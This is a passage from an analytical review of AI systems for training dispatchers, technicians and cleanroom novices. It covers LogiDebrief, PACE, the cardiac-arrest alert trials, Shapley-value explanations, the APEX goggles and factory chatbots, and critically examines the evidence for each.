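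Sim911 still sometimes invented details. These do limited harm when they come from the fictional caller, since real callers also get things wrong. An invented protocol step in the debrief would be worse, because the trainee might learn it.

### Why the debrief uses logic

*LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) found that simply giving a language model the transcript and the manual and asking what the trainee did wrong produced poor debriefs of long calls. In early tests with a small model, Llama 3.2, the success rate fell from about 78% to 42% as the material grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Real calls can last over 20 minutes and involve several protocols, as when a routine car crash turns out to include an injury and a fuel leak.

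The researchers and the department's experts therefore split the manual into separate requirements and wrote each in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. Chen and Ma report 1,651 requirements, while the earlier paper reports 2,215. The language model answers only narrow questions about the conversation, mostly with yes or no. Ordinary code handles the time limits, conditions and final result.

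One rule is that the call-taker must ask for the address in the first three turns. In the notation, this becomes:

◇[0, 3] (call-taker asks for the address)

The diamond means "at some point", and the brackets give the period in which the required action must happen. To check the rule, the program selects the trainee's words from the first three turns and uses the language model to determine whether they include a request for the address. If they do, the trainee has met the requirement.

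Suppose a trainee spends three turns asking what happened, who is hurt and whether the patient is breathing, and asks for the address in the fourth. The trainee fails because the limit for asking is three turns. The language model doesn't have to count turns or apply the limit, which it might get wrong when the prompt is long. An expert could change the limit to four turns without changing anything else.

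Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. For most animal bites, the call-taker should normally advise raising the injured limb, but for a snake bite they should warn against it. The program first establishes which services the call needs, what type of incident it is and whether there is a threat to life. It then drops the requirements that don't apply, so a trainee handling a burglary doesn't lose marks for skipping questions about animal bites.

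The final form combines related requirements. For the address, there are four:

- The call-taker asks for it early in the call.
- The caller gives an address that exists.
- The call-taker verifies it, for instance against nearby places.
- The call-taker confirms it again before the call ends.

The result is "yes" only if the call meets all four requirements. If the caller won't give an address, the result is "refused", which doesn't count against the trainee. For any other result, the debrief uses a template to name the requirement the trainee missed.

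Like the first surgical tutor's feedback, this explanation is faithful because the requirement it names is the one that produced the result. But the system gives no comparable account of how the language model reached its yes or no. The template also has the weakness Clancey found in MYCIN's rules, since it gives the missed step without the reason for that step. A trainee may remember to verify addresses more reliably after learning that a city can have two streets with almost the same name. The later version that Chen and Ma describe adds examples from the trainee's own call, which should at least clarify what the trainee did wrong.

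### How often the debrief is right

Chen and Ma report 94.3% to 95.9% agreement with experts on 1,244 real calls, compared with 87.8% for the best method that used a language model without the logic. The original results in *LogiDebrief* are F1 scores, which combine how often the program's answers of each kind were right with how many of the experts' answers of that kind it found. These results show that Chen and Ma's comparison mixes different measures.

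| F1 score on real calls | Checks for every call | Checks that depend on the incident | Whole form correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with manual and worked examples | 88.2% | 87.8% | 58.9% |
| OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model | 88.2% | 89.8% | 63.7% |
| Logic with GPT-4o | 95.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Logic with Llama 3.2 | 81.3% | 88.6% | 58.8% |

The logic made the most difference to whole forms, which count as correct only if every answer is right. It also helped the weaker Llama 3.2, which scored 26.9% on whole forms with the manual and worked examples but no logic. Even with the logic, Llama 3.2 did far worse than GPT-4o, because the code can only combine the yes-or-no answers the model gives it. The two strong models that failed without logic date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better with a long prompt. The rules would still let an expert trace a wrong result to a particular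 question or time limit.

The score for whole forms is close to the scores for single checks. If errors were scattered at random, a form with ten checks would usually be entirely correct much less often than any single check, so the errors must have been concentrated in a small number of calls, perhaps those with poor transcripts or an unusual incident. A trainee who found one wrong answer in a debrief would have reason to doubt the rest.

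Experienced call-takers handled these calls and made few mistakes, so the researchers also tested the program on 13,200 simulated calls in which scripted call-takers knew only 25%, 50% or 75% of the requirements. The scores were similar, between 94.0% and 95.6%.

A disagreement isn't always the program's fault, since it sometimes caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But suppose that it misjudges 5% of steps, whether or not the trainee did them. Over 100 steps, a good trainee who does 90 and misses 10 would receive:

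- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct criticisms
- 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 mistaken criticisms

About a third of the criticisms (4.5 out of 14) would be wrong, even though the program is right 95% of the time. A weak trainee doing only 50 of the steps would receive 47.5 correct criticisms and 2.5 mistaken ones, so only 5% would be wrong. The share of mistaken criticism would therefore rise as trainees improve.

The program would also credit the weak trainee with 2.5 steps that they had missed. These errors are probably more dangerous, because a trainee has no reason to question praise. The program sends a check to a human reviewer when the language model's stated confidence is below 70%, but this doesn't help when the model is wrong and its stated confidence is higher.

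In a study with 27 people, mostly trainees but also staff, 93% preferred LogiDebrief's feedback to a human reviewer's without being told which was which. LogiDebrief took less than 30 seconds for an average call, compared with 11.5 minutes for a human reviewer. Call-takers normally get feedback at the end of a shift, when they may have handled more than 80 calls and can't remember the one under discussion. Quick feedback should help people learn, but the study measured participants' opinions of the feedback, not how they did on later calls.

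### When a trainee disputes the feedback

The 190 users completed 1,120 sessions in six months. The system recorded 5,244 minutes of audio, an average of less than half an hour per user, whereas Sherlock's learners practised for about 20 hours. Users could report an error at any time, and quality assurance staff checked each report against the recording, the activity log and the reason given in the debrief.

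Staff concluded that in 28.24% of the reports, the trainee had made the mistake and the system was right. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address. In the recording, the trainee asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling or checking the cross-streets.

Chen and Ma attribute such reports to stress, partly because people at every level of experience made them. A simpler explanation for this one is that the trainee thought asking for an address was the same as verifying it. If so, repeating that they had missed the verification step wouldn't help. It might help to show them how what they did differed from what the protocol requires, just as contrasts with a likely mistake improved people's choice of exercises.

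Chen and Ma use the figure to argue that developers shouldn't change the system whenever a user complains. That is sensible, since removing a rule because trainees find it frustrating would make the training worse. But staff did not blame the trainee in about 72% of the reports, so most complaints deserved attention.

A trainee who is right to dispute the AI's assessment depends mainly on the human review. The reviewers know the protocols and can listen to the call, so they protect the trainee much better than an appeal to the same AI would. However, they also see the AI's reasons, and experts sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing an AI's answer, as some pathologists did in Rosbach and colleagues' study. Reviewers who expect stressed trainees to blame the system may be even more likely to side with the AI. The department could reduce this risk by having reviewers judge the recording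 before they see the debrief, and by publishing how often trainees win their disputes.

Sometimes the rule may be wrong. If a caller begins by giving their address, a good call-taker might go straight to verifying it. Read literally, the rule about the first three turns would still penalise the call-taker for not asking for the address. A reviewer could give the trainee credit and ask the developers to correct the rule, but only if the trainee reports the problem. Reviewing a random sample of undisputed debriefs would help to find other errors, including undeserved praise.

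### Making practice hard enough

Early debriefs mainly listed what the trainee had missed, and after a hard call the list could be long even if the trainee had done many things well. The developers changed the debrief to mention successful steps and good communication alongside each mistake. Users who faced very complex scenarios then completed 89% of their sessions, up from 76%, although the scenarios were no easier.

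This is encouraging, because people learn little from practice they abandon. But Chen and Ma compared sessions before and after the change, and throughout the six months the team was also improving other parts of the system and users were gaining experience. To isolate the effect of the praise, the researchers could have randomly assigned trainees to the two kinds of debrief over the same period. They could also have checked whether the praise made trainees less likely to correct their mistakes.

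Chen and Ma measure how hard a call is with a complexity index:

complexity = N ÷ 15.6 + D + C

N is the number of actions the protocol requires, D is the number of departments involved (police, fire or medical), and C is the number of caller characteristics, such as age or emotion, that the scenario uses. The protocols require 15.6 actions on average. In 940 longer sessions, each extra unit of complexity was associated with a fall of 6.7 percentage points in trainees' scores and a rise of 2.6 points in the rate at which they wrongly blamed the system. That rise could be due to stress, or to trainees having more mistakes to dispute.

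Chen and Ma recommend a complexity of 1.34 to 1.57 and describe this as that many times harder than average, which doesn't fit their formula. A call with eight required actions, one department and no special caller characteristics scores 8 ÷ 15.6 + 1 = 1.51, within the range, even though it has only about half the average number of actions. More importantly, they chose the range because trainees found it challenging but manageable, and did not compare how much people learned from easier and harder calls.

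### Choosing the next call

A trainee also needs to practice the right skills. Forgetting to check whether a patient is conscious, for example, would cause problems in calls about choking, drowning, overdoses and cardiac arrest. A trainer with 12 trainees would need about 83 hours to review one day's practice calls in full, so weaknesses like this can go unnoticed for weeks.

Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *PACE*, describe a program that tracks each trainee's skills and recommends the next scenarios. It uses a map of 1,053 linked items, including questions to ask, instructions to give and the conditions that make them necessary. For each skill, it stores its belief about the trainee as a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible levels of mastery from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. Evidence of skill adds to α and evidence of a weakness adds to β, and the average estimate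 is:

estimated mastery = α ÷ (α + β)

The table starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every level of mastery as equally likely. If the trainee did the right thing only after the caller prompted them, α rises by 0.5. A misconception adds 1.5 to β, whereas a slip adds only 0.5, because someone who understands a step can still forget it once.

| What happened | α | β | Estimated mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
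| No evidence yet | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prompted success | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Misconception on a later call | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.375 |

If the later mistake had been a slip, the estimate would have returned to 0.5. A language model classifies the mistake, so a wrong classification would affect what the trainee practises next.

PACE also uses results on one skill to adjust its estimates for similar skills, since it can't test all of them directly. It multiplies the mastery of the tested skill by a similarity of up to 1, then averages the result with the current estimate for the other skill. Oddly, this means that good evidence about one skill can lower the estimate for another. For example, if a trainee has a mastery of 0.9 on the tested skill and an estimated 0.8 on the other, and the similarity is 0.8, the new estimate for the second skill is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.76.

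Skills also fade without practice. PACE models this with a power law:

mastery after a gap = mastery before × (1 + κ × days)^−ψ

Here ψ is the trainee's rate of forgetting and κ sets the time scale. If κ is 0.1, a trainee with a ψ of 0.25 would fall from 0.9 to about 0.64 after 30 days but only to 0.55 after 60, since most of the loss comes early. A trainee who forgets faster, with a ψ of 0.45, would be down to 0.48 after 30 days and would need to revisit the skill sooner.

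For the first 15 sessions, PACE only observes. It then recommends five scenarios at a time from a list of 297, favouring those it expects will most raise its estimates of the trainee's mastery. It sometimes tries scenarios whose benefit is less certain, in case they turn out to be better. As with the surgical tutors, improvement is measured by the AI's own assessments.

Chen and colleagues report that PACE brought simulated "fast learners", played by language models, to competence 19.5% faster than the best alternative (22.2 sessions compared with 27.6). For simulated "struggling learners", also played by language models, PACE was only about 8% faster (44.1 sessions compared with 47.9). The researchers gave each simulated trainee a rate of learning and a rate of forgetting, the same two quantities that PACE estimates, and real trainees may be less predictable.

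In the other main result, PACE's recommendations agreed with real training officers' decisions in 881 of 923 past cases (95.45%). This suggests that PACE could save officers time, since it took an average of 34 seconds to do what Chen and colleagues estimate takes a person 11.58 minutes. The agreement doesn't show that the recommendations produce better call-takers. PACE could have improved on the officers' choices only in the 42 cases where they differed, and nobody has tested whether it was right in those.

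Chen and Ma acknowledge that their study of the whole system also does not measure transfer from practice to live calls, and they suggest following trainees through certification and reviews of their real calls. The department already reviews about 3% of real calls by hand, so it could use those reviews to compare trainees who used the system with others who spent the same time in ordinary training.

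### Alerts during real calls

The Nashville system has no access to live emergency calls. In Copenhagen, by contrast, an AI analyzed live calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. *To explain or not to explain?* describes how every minute without chest compressions lowers the patient's chance of survival. The Danish tool gave no reasons for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, and was not meant to teach dispatchers.

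Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an AI that alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests in a randomised trial in 2018 and 2019. Whenever the AI flagged a call, the program randomly showed or withheld the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% of the 336 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

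Across all the calls it processed, the AI itself detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. But about 82% of the alerts were false, so dispatchers who had seen many of them had some reason to ignore the next one. Following every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%, which may be reasonable given the extra cases recognised.

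Blomberg and colleagues later thought they should have given dispatchers more training on the tool. Explaining the alerts, for example by showing which of the caller's words had triggered them, might also have helped, but the trial did not test this. A dispatcher who saw those words could have asked a follow-up question about the patient's breathing, instead of having to accept or ignore the alert.

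*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed studies published since 2021 and found only two randomised trials, with no consistent improvement across outcomes. The more recent trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), took place in Sweden and had a slightly better result than the other. It covered 1,245 situations in which at least two patients with less urgent conditions were waiting for the next ambulance. In about half of these, chosen at random, an AI marked the patient it rated at highest risk.

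Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the AI and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make it non-significant. Dispatchers chose the patient the AI picked in 80.9% of cases. The AI was right more often when the display showed high confidence (78.5%) than when it showed low confidence (67.4%), but dispatchers followed it about as often in both cases.

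Spangler and colleagues also found no sign that dispatchers were learning from the AI. Over the nearly four years of the trial, the odds that dispatchers made a correct decision without it stayed the same from month to month.

This isn't strong evidence that dispatchers can't learn from such a tool. The tool marked a patient only about 20 times a month across all dispatchers, and new staff may have replaced some who had learned from it. The screen also showed dispatchers the AI's choice but not which patient had actually been sicker. Ambulance crews record this information when they arrive, so a dispatch centre could have trainees practise on old cases and show them the outcome after they choose.

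## AI assistants for maintenance technicians and new operators

The Copenhagen dispatchers received alerts without explanations. Factories use similar alerts to warn that a machine is likely to fail, and some developers now add explanations. Technicians can also get help with repairs from goggles that show the next step of a procedure or from chatbots that draw on manuals and old repair records. These tools are already close to daily work, but there is less evidence about what people learn from them than from Sherlock or the surgical tutors. Companies report heavy use and shorter training, but neither shows what a technician could do without the tool.

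### Explaining why a pump might fail

A factory can repair a pump after it breaks, replace its parts on a fixed schedule, or use predictive maintenance, which means monitoring the pump's condition and acting shortly before it fails. Suppose an AI puts the risk of a pump failing this week at 0.70, based on its temperature and vibration. This figure is commonly explained with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here, the program divides the change in predicted risk from a baseline among the sensor readings.

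The program first works out what the AI would predict if it knew only some of the readings, usually by filling in the missing ones with typical values from past data:

- Neither reading known: 0.10
- Temperature only: 0.30
- Vibration only: 0.20
- Both: 0.70

The credit for a reading depends on whether it comes first or second, so the program averages over both orders.

| Order | Added by temperature | Added by vibration |
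|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Vibration first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.60, the rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.70. Ten readings can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs usually rely on shortcuts or estimates.

These values don't show how the readings work together. Temperature alone adds 0.20 and vibration alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60. Half of that rise comes from the combination, and the method splits that half equally between the two readings. Suppose the technician finds that the vibration sensor has come loose and its reading is worthless. Subtracting the credit for vibration from the total would suggest a remaining risk of 0.45, but the AI's prediction from temperature alone is 0.30, which the technician cannot work out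 from the displayed values.

A more serious problem is that Shapley values measure how much each reading contributed to a prediction, and a reading can help predict a failure without causing it. Friction from a worn bearing, for example, makes a pump run hotter and vibrate more. A novice who sees temperature at the top of the list might improve the cooling. That could lower both the temperature and the AI's risk estimate while the bearing continued to wear out.

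In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) divide diagnosis into four stages: noticing something unusual, deciding whether it is a fault, finding the component responsible and estimating how severe the damage is. The list of values for the pump helps mainly with the first two. The technician still has to find the bearing, judge how long it will last and choose a repair. Pashami and colleagues think the success of predictive maintenance depends much less on how accurate the alerts are than on how operators respond. To repair a wind turbine, for instance, someone has to find the spare part, arrange transport, check who is available and wait for suitable weather. The AI that raised the alert may have no information about any of these.

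Shapley values also leave out the safe order of work. Before opening a pump, a technician has to stop it, disconnect the power, close the valves on both sides, release the pressure and confirm what is still inside. The two workers at the Toledo refinery died after opening a vessel that held naphtha. A technician with a perfect explanation of a pump's failure risk could still make that kind of mistake.

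### Rewriting the explanation for plant staff

Software that calculates Shapley values usually presents them as plots made for data scientists. *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, sets out a method for turning these plots into text and simpler graphics for people who don't specialise in machine learning. The method uses flowcharts. One covers the plot for a single prediction, and another covers the plot for the whole model.

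For a model that predicts wear in a pump's thrust bearing, Amin laid the explanation over a sketch of the pump's performance curve, a standard diagram that shows the flow at which the pump runs most efficiently. Running a pump far from that point tends to wear it out, so the diagram connects the AI's output to something an operator can adjust.

Clearer wording can't add information that the values don't contain. In another of Amin's cases, which involved a gearbox in a pump that feeds a boiler, the two readings that most influenced one prediction were the current vibration and the vibration just before it. This may well be a faithful explanation of the model, but a technician who reads it still has to find out why the gearbox is vibrating.

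Amin also tried LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to many slightly altered copies of the input. LIME gave two different explanations for the same gas turbine reading, which can happen because it alters the input at random. A specialist might run it several times and notice the disagreement, but a novice who received one written explanation would have no reason to suspect that another run could give a different one.

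Amin checked the explanations for the pump against the affinity laws, which predict how a pump will perform at a different speed. If the speed rises by 10%, the flow rises by about 10%, the pressure by 21% and the power by 33%. Amin sorted the pump's data into categories using these laws, sorted them again using the Shapley values, and measured how often the two agreed.

Checking the explanations against the affinity laws is a sensible way to test whether they would mislead a technician about pumps, but a weaker test of whether they are faithful to the AI. If the AI had learned something false about pumps, a faithful explanation should conflict with the textbook, and the technician would need to see the conflict. A program that adjusted every explanation to agree with the affinity laws would hide those errors.

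The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook to explainable AI from the perspective of people who work in plants, in industries such as chemicals, paper and metals. It draws on eight industrial cases that 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden worked on between 2022 and 2025. The project focused on methods that explain a complex model after developers have built it, such as lists of influential readings. However, one of the main findings is that users in many industrial settings need to understand causes, which these lists don't provide. The guidebook recommends explanations that fit how users already think about their equipment and let them explore and ask questions.

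The EXPLAIN Project also found that, besides explanations, workers' trust depends on whether they can control the AI and whether it stays useful in their daily tasks over the long term. Giving them control is difficult because retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so a false alert that an operator corrects could return on the next shift.

Developers treat the AI and the explanation as two separate things, each of which can be right or wrong, but operators often don't. A bad explanation could therefore lead operators to dismiss a correct alert. Misplaced boxes had a similar effect on the people inspecting chocolate. A sensible-looking list of readings could also make a false alert more believable.

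Plant data pose a difficulty that photographs don't, because the order of events matters. A temperature rise before vibration starts could point to a different fault from a rise afterwards. A list of current values doesn't show which came first. A simple chart of both readings over the past day might be more useful to a novice, provided it also showed a healthy pump's readings.

### Goggles that guide each step

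Even when technicians know what to do, doing it in the right order and with the right settings is difficult. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe APEX, a system that helps with this, in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*. They built it for microfabrication, the manufacture of devices with microscopic parts, and used it to make flexible probes that record brain signals. The work takes place in a cleanroom with vacuum chambers, plasma and chemical solvents. Making one device can take weeks or months, and a single wrong setting can ruin it.

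The user wears mixed-reality goggles, which show live video of the room with instructions drawn over it. Four programs, all of which use language models that can interpret images, divide the work:

1. The first program asks what the user wants to make and chooses the written procedures, in order, from a library that experts have prepared. If the library has no suitable procedure, the program can search published literature and draft one.
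2. The second describes what the goggles see, including the equipment, the readings on its displays and what the user's hands are doing. The goggles also track the user's eyes and build a map of the room.
3. The third works out which step the user has reached. It makes a guess for each recent image and takes a majority vote.
4. The fourth compares what the user is doing with what the step requires, points out mistakes and shows the next action. It also keeps a timed log, which the user can ask questions about.

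In one example, the procedure required the user to etch a device with plasma at 50 watts for 30 seconds. The user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds, and APEX displayed an alert with the correct settings. The alert prevents the error but doesn't explain why the etching needs 50 watts or whether more power for less time would have the same effect. MYCIN's rules also left out the reasons. Lin and colleagues include the rationale behind each operation among the things beginners have to learn.

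The vote in the third step also produces a confidence score. Suppose four of the last five images point to step 4, and the language model's average confidence in those four guesses is 0.85. Weighting this by the share of votes gives:

0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68

If the threshold for this procedure is 0.7, APEX reviews its log and, if the sequence of steps doesn't make sense, asks the user which step they are on. It does the same if the user seems to have skipped a step or gone back. An expert can answer easily, but a novice who has lost their place is the least able to answer and the most likely to have made the sequence confusing. The confidence comes from the language model's own rating of its evidence, so APEX could also be confidently wrong and not ask.

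APEX identified the current step with 53% higher accuracy, on average, than general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano. But those models got only a list of the steps and one image, and a vacuum chamber can look much the same before and after an important step. APEX also ran on a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its advantage probably came from the plan and memory its developers added. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better with a single image.

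Lin and colleagues then compared how experts, novices with APEX and novices with only the equipment manual performed the plasma etching procedure. They tracked how much of the procedure each person had completed over time. By the time the experts had finished, the novices with the manual had either not completed the procedure or not started it. In their first session, the novices with APEX performed about as well as the experts.

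The comparison has three weaknesses. Lin and colleagues don't state how many people were in each group, and there may have been only two or three, since their graphs use solid and dashed lines to tell individuals apart. They also compared APEX with a manual, but people normally learn this work from a mentor, so the result doesn't show how APEX compares with ordinary training. Finally, they report no test of the novices after taking the goggles away, so we don't know whether someone who has followed the 3D instructions through a procedure once would remember it the next day.

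Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that APEX shortens the learning of these skills from months or years to hours. They support this with a schematic drawing of learning curves, not measurements. They did show that novices can complete a difficult procedure on the first day with help, which is valuable in itself. Five of the authors work for UltraReality Technology, and most of them helped develop the goggles' software, so a trial by an independent laboratory would be particularly useful.

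APEX also depends on having a correct written procedure and on seeing what matters. It can handle some surprises. For example, when a vacuum error interrupted a wafer coating, it guided the user through resetting the equipment, repositioning the wafer holder and continuing. But a camera can't detect a contaminated solvent or the smell of a leak. A procedure that the AI had drafted from published papers would be even riskier for a novice, who couldn't tell whether a step was missing.

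### Chatbots in the factory and the repair shop

Rockwell Automation makes industrial control equipment. When a machine stalled at one of its factories in Singapore, engineering assistant Mangleswaran Mahalingam used to search hundreds of pages of a manual for an error code and the recommended fix. *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026), an article published by Microsoft, describes the AI assistant that technicians there now use. The assistant combines the machines' manuals with data from the factory's software and the knowledge of experienced workers. Such assistants typically find the most relevant passages and use a language model to write an answer from them, so a technician can describe a fault in ordinary words.

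The figures available for Singapore cover the whole factory. Control Global's *Rockwell Automation looks within to transform manufacturing* reports a 2025 talk by Bob Buttermore, Rockwell's chief supply chain officer. He said that "time to competency", the time a new worker needs to become capable of the job, had improved by 60%, labour efficiency by 33% and quality by 25%. ABI Research's *Rockwell's Singapore Facility Recognized by World Economic Forum as Global Lighthouse* gives later figures, including a 67% reduction in time to competency and 35% fewer defects.

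Rockwell Automation attributes the faster onboarding and other gains to more than 50 digital and AI tools, not just the chatbot. These tools include automated quality control and systems that predict breakdowns. The changes Buttermore listed also include mobile robots that move materials around a warehouse. Some of these tools may have shortened training by making the jobs simpler, which is a benefit but has little to do with learning to diagnose faults.

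The 60% figure is also ambiguous. If training used to take ten weeks, a 60% reduction would bring it down to four. But if "improvement" means that people become competent 60% faster, training would take 10 ÷ 1.6 = 6.25 weeks.

More importantly, neither Control Global nor ABI Research explains how the factory decides that someone is competent. If new workers qualify once they can do the job using the assistant, it will shorten the time to competency even if they learn less than their predecessors. If they have to qualify without it, a 67% reduction would be remarkable. Neither account gives figures for wrong advice, injuries or workers' performance when the tools are unavailable. Rockwell also has a commercial interest in the results, since it uses its own factories to pilot what it sells.

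In 2026, Bobcat, which makes small loaders and excavators, introduced a similar assistant to help technicians at its North American dealers diagnose faults and find past repairs more quickly (The Construction Index, *Bobcat rolls out AI troubleshooting tool*, 2026). Raczon's *From CES to 600 Techs a Day* (2026) reports that 600 technicians use it each day.

The 600 technicians who use the assistant every day far outnumber the participants in any of the trials of Sherlock, APEX or the surgical tutors. This suggests that technicians find it worth consulting, because few would keep opening a tool that wasted their time. But technicians who had come to depend on the assistant would also use it every day, so we can't tell from the number of users whether it helps them or they rely on it too much. Accuracy also matters more with this many users. If each technician asked one question a day and the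 assistant were right 95% of the time, it would give 30 wrong answers daily. Some would only waste an hour, but others could concern a hydraulic line under pressure or a raised loader arm.

### Capturing what experts haven't written down

ABI Research lists dependence on "tacit worker knowledge", know-how that nobody has written down, as one of the Singapore factory's problems. The factory makes more than 1,000 products and switches its lines between them over 20,000 times a year, or about 55 times a day. Presumably, many of the small adjustments this requires are not in any manual.

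Sherlock's developers spent years interviewing technicians about the reasoning behind each step of a repair. APEX and the chatbots collect expertise with much less effort, from records of work that people are doing anyway, but these records contain less of the reasoning.

APEX uses goggles to record how experts move their hands and where they look, then guides beginners with the recordings. A recording might show that an expert always glances at a pressure gauge before opening a chamber, but not what reading would have made the expert stop, unless that reading came up during the recording. The recordings will also contain habits that serve no purpose, and a beginner can't tell these from the essential ones.

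Repair records can also mislead an assistant when a repair works for a reason nobody recorded. Suppose a machine keeps stopping because a connector is loose. A technician replaces the cable, pushing the connector firmly into place, and the machine starts. The technician logs "replaced cable", so the assistant recommends a new cable the next time the fault occurs. This works again because replacing the cable reseats the connector, and the log now contains two successful cable replacements. After a year, the assistant has strong evidence for the wrong diagnosis, and the new technicians wrongly believe that this machine wears out its cables.

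An experienced technician might break the cycle by trying the connector first. A company could also ask technicians to record what they tested before each repair and why they suspected that part, which would make the log more like Sherlock's interviews. The language model could prompt them for this right after the repair, while they still remember. Busy technicians may resent this, though, and hurried answers could be no better than the old log.

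### A shorter apprenticeship, or none

Supporters of these assistants can argue that apprentices waste much of their time waiting for an experienced colleague, searching manuals and standing by while someone else handles the interesting fault. An assistant that answers immediately, at any hour, would let them deal with more faults each week and see how experts solved similar ones. Sherlock's results give this argument some support, since Sherlock also gave beginners more practice on difficult faults.

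The opposing argument is that a technician who follows instructions gets the machine running without diagnosing anything. Parker had the same objection to the aids the US Air Force used before Sherlock, and the experiments with navigation arrows and coding assistants also support it.

Which argument is right probably depends on which part of the job the tool takes over. Technicians learn very little from searching hundreds of pages for an error code, so they lose little when a chatbot does it. But apprentices are supposed to learn how to decide whether the code means a bad sensor or a jammed part. An assistant could return the right page with three similar past repairs and leave that decision to the technician, or it could name the part to replace. Both would save time, though naming the part would usually save more.

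Maintenance has one advantage over reading scans, which is that technicians quickly see whether the machine starts. However, as the loose connector shows, a successful repair doesn't confirm that the diagnosis was correct.

Guidance could also fade as the technician improves. APEX already distinguishes between showing the next action and warning about a mistake. A novice could see every instruction during the first few sessions, and later APEX could intervene only after an error. Dangerous steps would still need a warning beforehand, even for experienced users. The results of the medical novices who practised with an AI for half of their training and then without it suggest that such a schedule can work, though they were judging images rather than operating equipment.

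Rockwell has a good opportunity to test this. It planned to bring its Ohio factory up to the standard of the one in Singapore and then use the same tools in a new Wisconsin plant, due to open around the end of 2028. At either site, it could give the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its new technicians immediately and to the other half after three months. Just before the second group got it, everyone would diagnose the same simulated faults without help, including a few that are not in the manuals or logs.

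Even if technicians always have the assistant, the result matters where wrong advice could injure someone, because they have to know enough to reject it. It matters much less for a jammed packaging line, where a wrong answer wastes an hour. The assistants also depend on experienced workers for knowledge that no manual contains. As those workers retire and the machines change, someone will have to work out the new faults, and technicians who have only followed instructions will be poorly prepared to do it.

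## How well the cases test trustworthiness

Researchers have tested the main systems in this field with very different degrees of rigour.

| Case | Who learned | What the system explained | Comparison | Did the AI make mistakes? | Test without the AI | Longest delay | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | Air Force technicians | Troubleshooting steps | On-the-job training | None planned | Yes | 5–6 months | Simulated faults |
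| Siemens heatmaps | Factory workers | Where a defect might be | Same AI without heatmap | Yes, on 5 of 200 boards | No | – | Photographs of real boards |
| Lung scans | Medical novices | Features of the nodule | No AI, or AI without features | Yes, in 5 of 30 cases | Yes | No long delay | Real scans |
| Brain surgery tutors | Medical students | Movements to correct | Human teaching | Not measured | Yes | Minutes | Simulator |
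| Nashville call-taking | Trainees and staff | Protocol steps missed | None | Yes, on roughly 5% of checks | No | – | Simulated calls |
| APEX goggles | Cleanroom novices | Next step and errors | Equipment manual | Not reported | No | – | Real equipment |
| Factory and repair chatbots | New operators, technicians | Likely fixes | None | Not reported | No | – | Real work |

Sherlock is the only one of these systems whose learners took another test months later, but those learners never had to notice wrong advice. The heatmap and lung scan experiments did include wrong advice, but only five instances each. They are also the only two that compared the same AI with and without the explanation. The systems closest to daily work, the goggles and the chatbots, have the weakest tests. None of the seven cases shows whether fewer people came to harm.

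### Ratings and behaviour

People can rate a system highly and still use it badly or learn little from it, as in the experiments on cognitive forcing and Othello. Poor ratings can also mislead. Surgery students taught by a resident with the AI's data were more frustrated than those taught by the AI alone, but they did better.

It is better to measure reliance directly, but this takes plenty of wrong outputs. If a technician truly accepts a share r of wrong diagnoses, and the test contains n of them, the margin of error is roughly:

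1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

If a technician accepts 30% of wrong diagnoses, the margin of error on that rate is about 40 percentage points when the test includes five wrong diagnoses, 13 with 50 and 6 with 200. Testing more people on the same five mistakes gives a better average for those five, but the next mistake may be much easier or harder to spot. The test should also use mistakes the AI really made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

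### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers test a language model's explanations by altering the question, because nobody can look up the true cause of its answer. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should mention a factor if and only if it influenced the decision.

Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 faults, and its developers then alter the flow reading in each one:

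| | Explanation mentions flow | Explanation omits flow |
|---|---|---|
| Altering flow changes the diagnosis | 30 | 10 |
| Altering flow changes nothing | 30 | 30 |

The explanation mentions flow in 75% of the cases where flow mattered, which sounds good, but also in half of the cases where it didn't. The correlation between influence and mention accounts for both kinds of error:

(30 × 30 − 30 × 10) ÷ √(60 × 40 × 40 × 60) = 0.25

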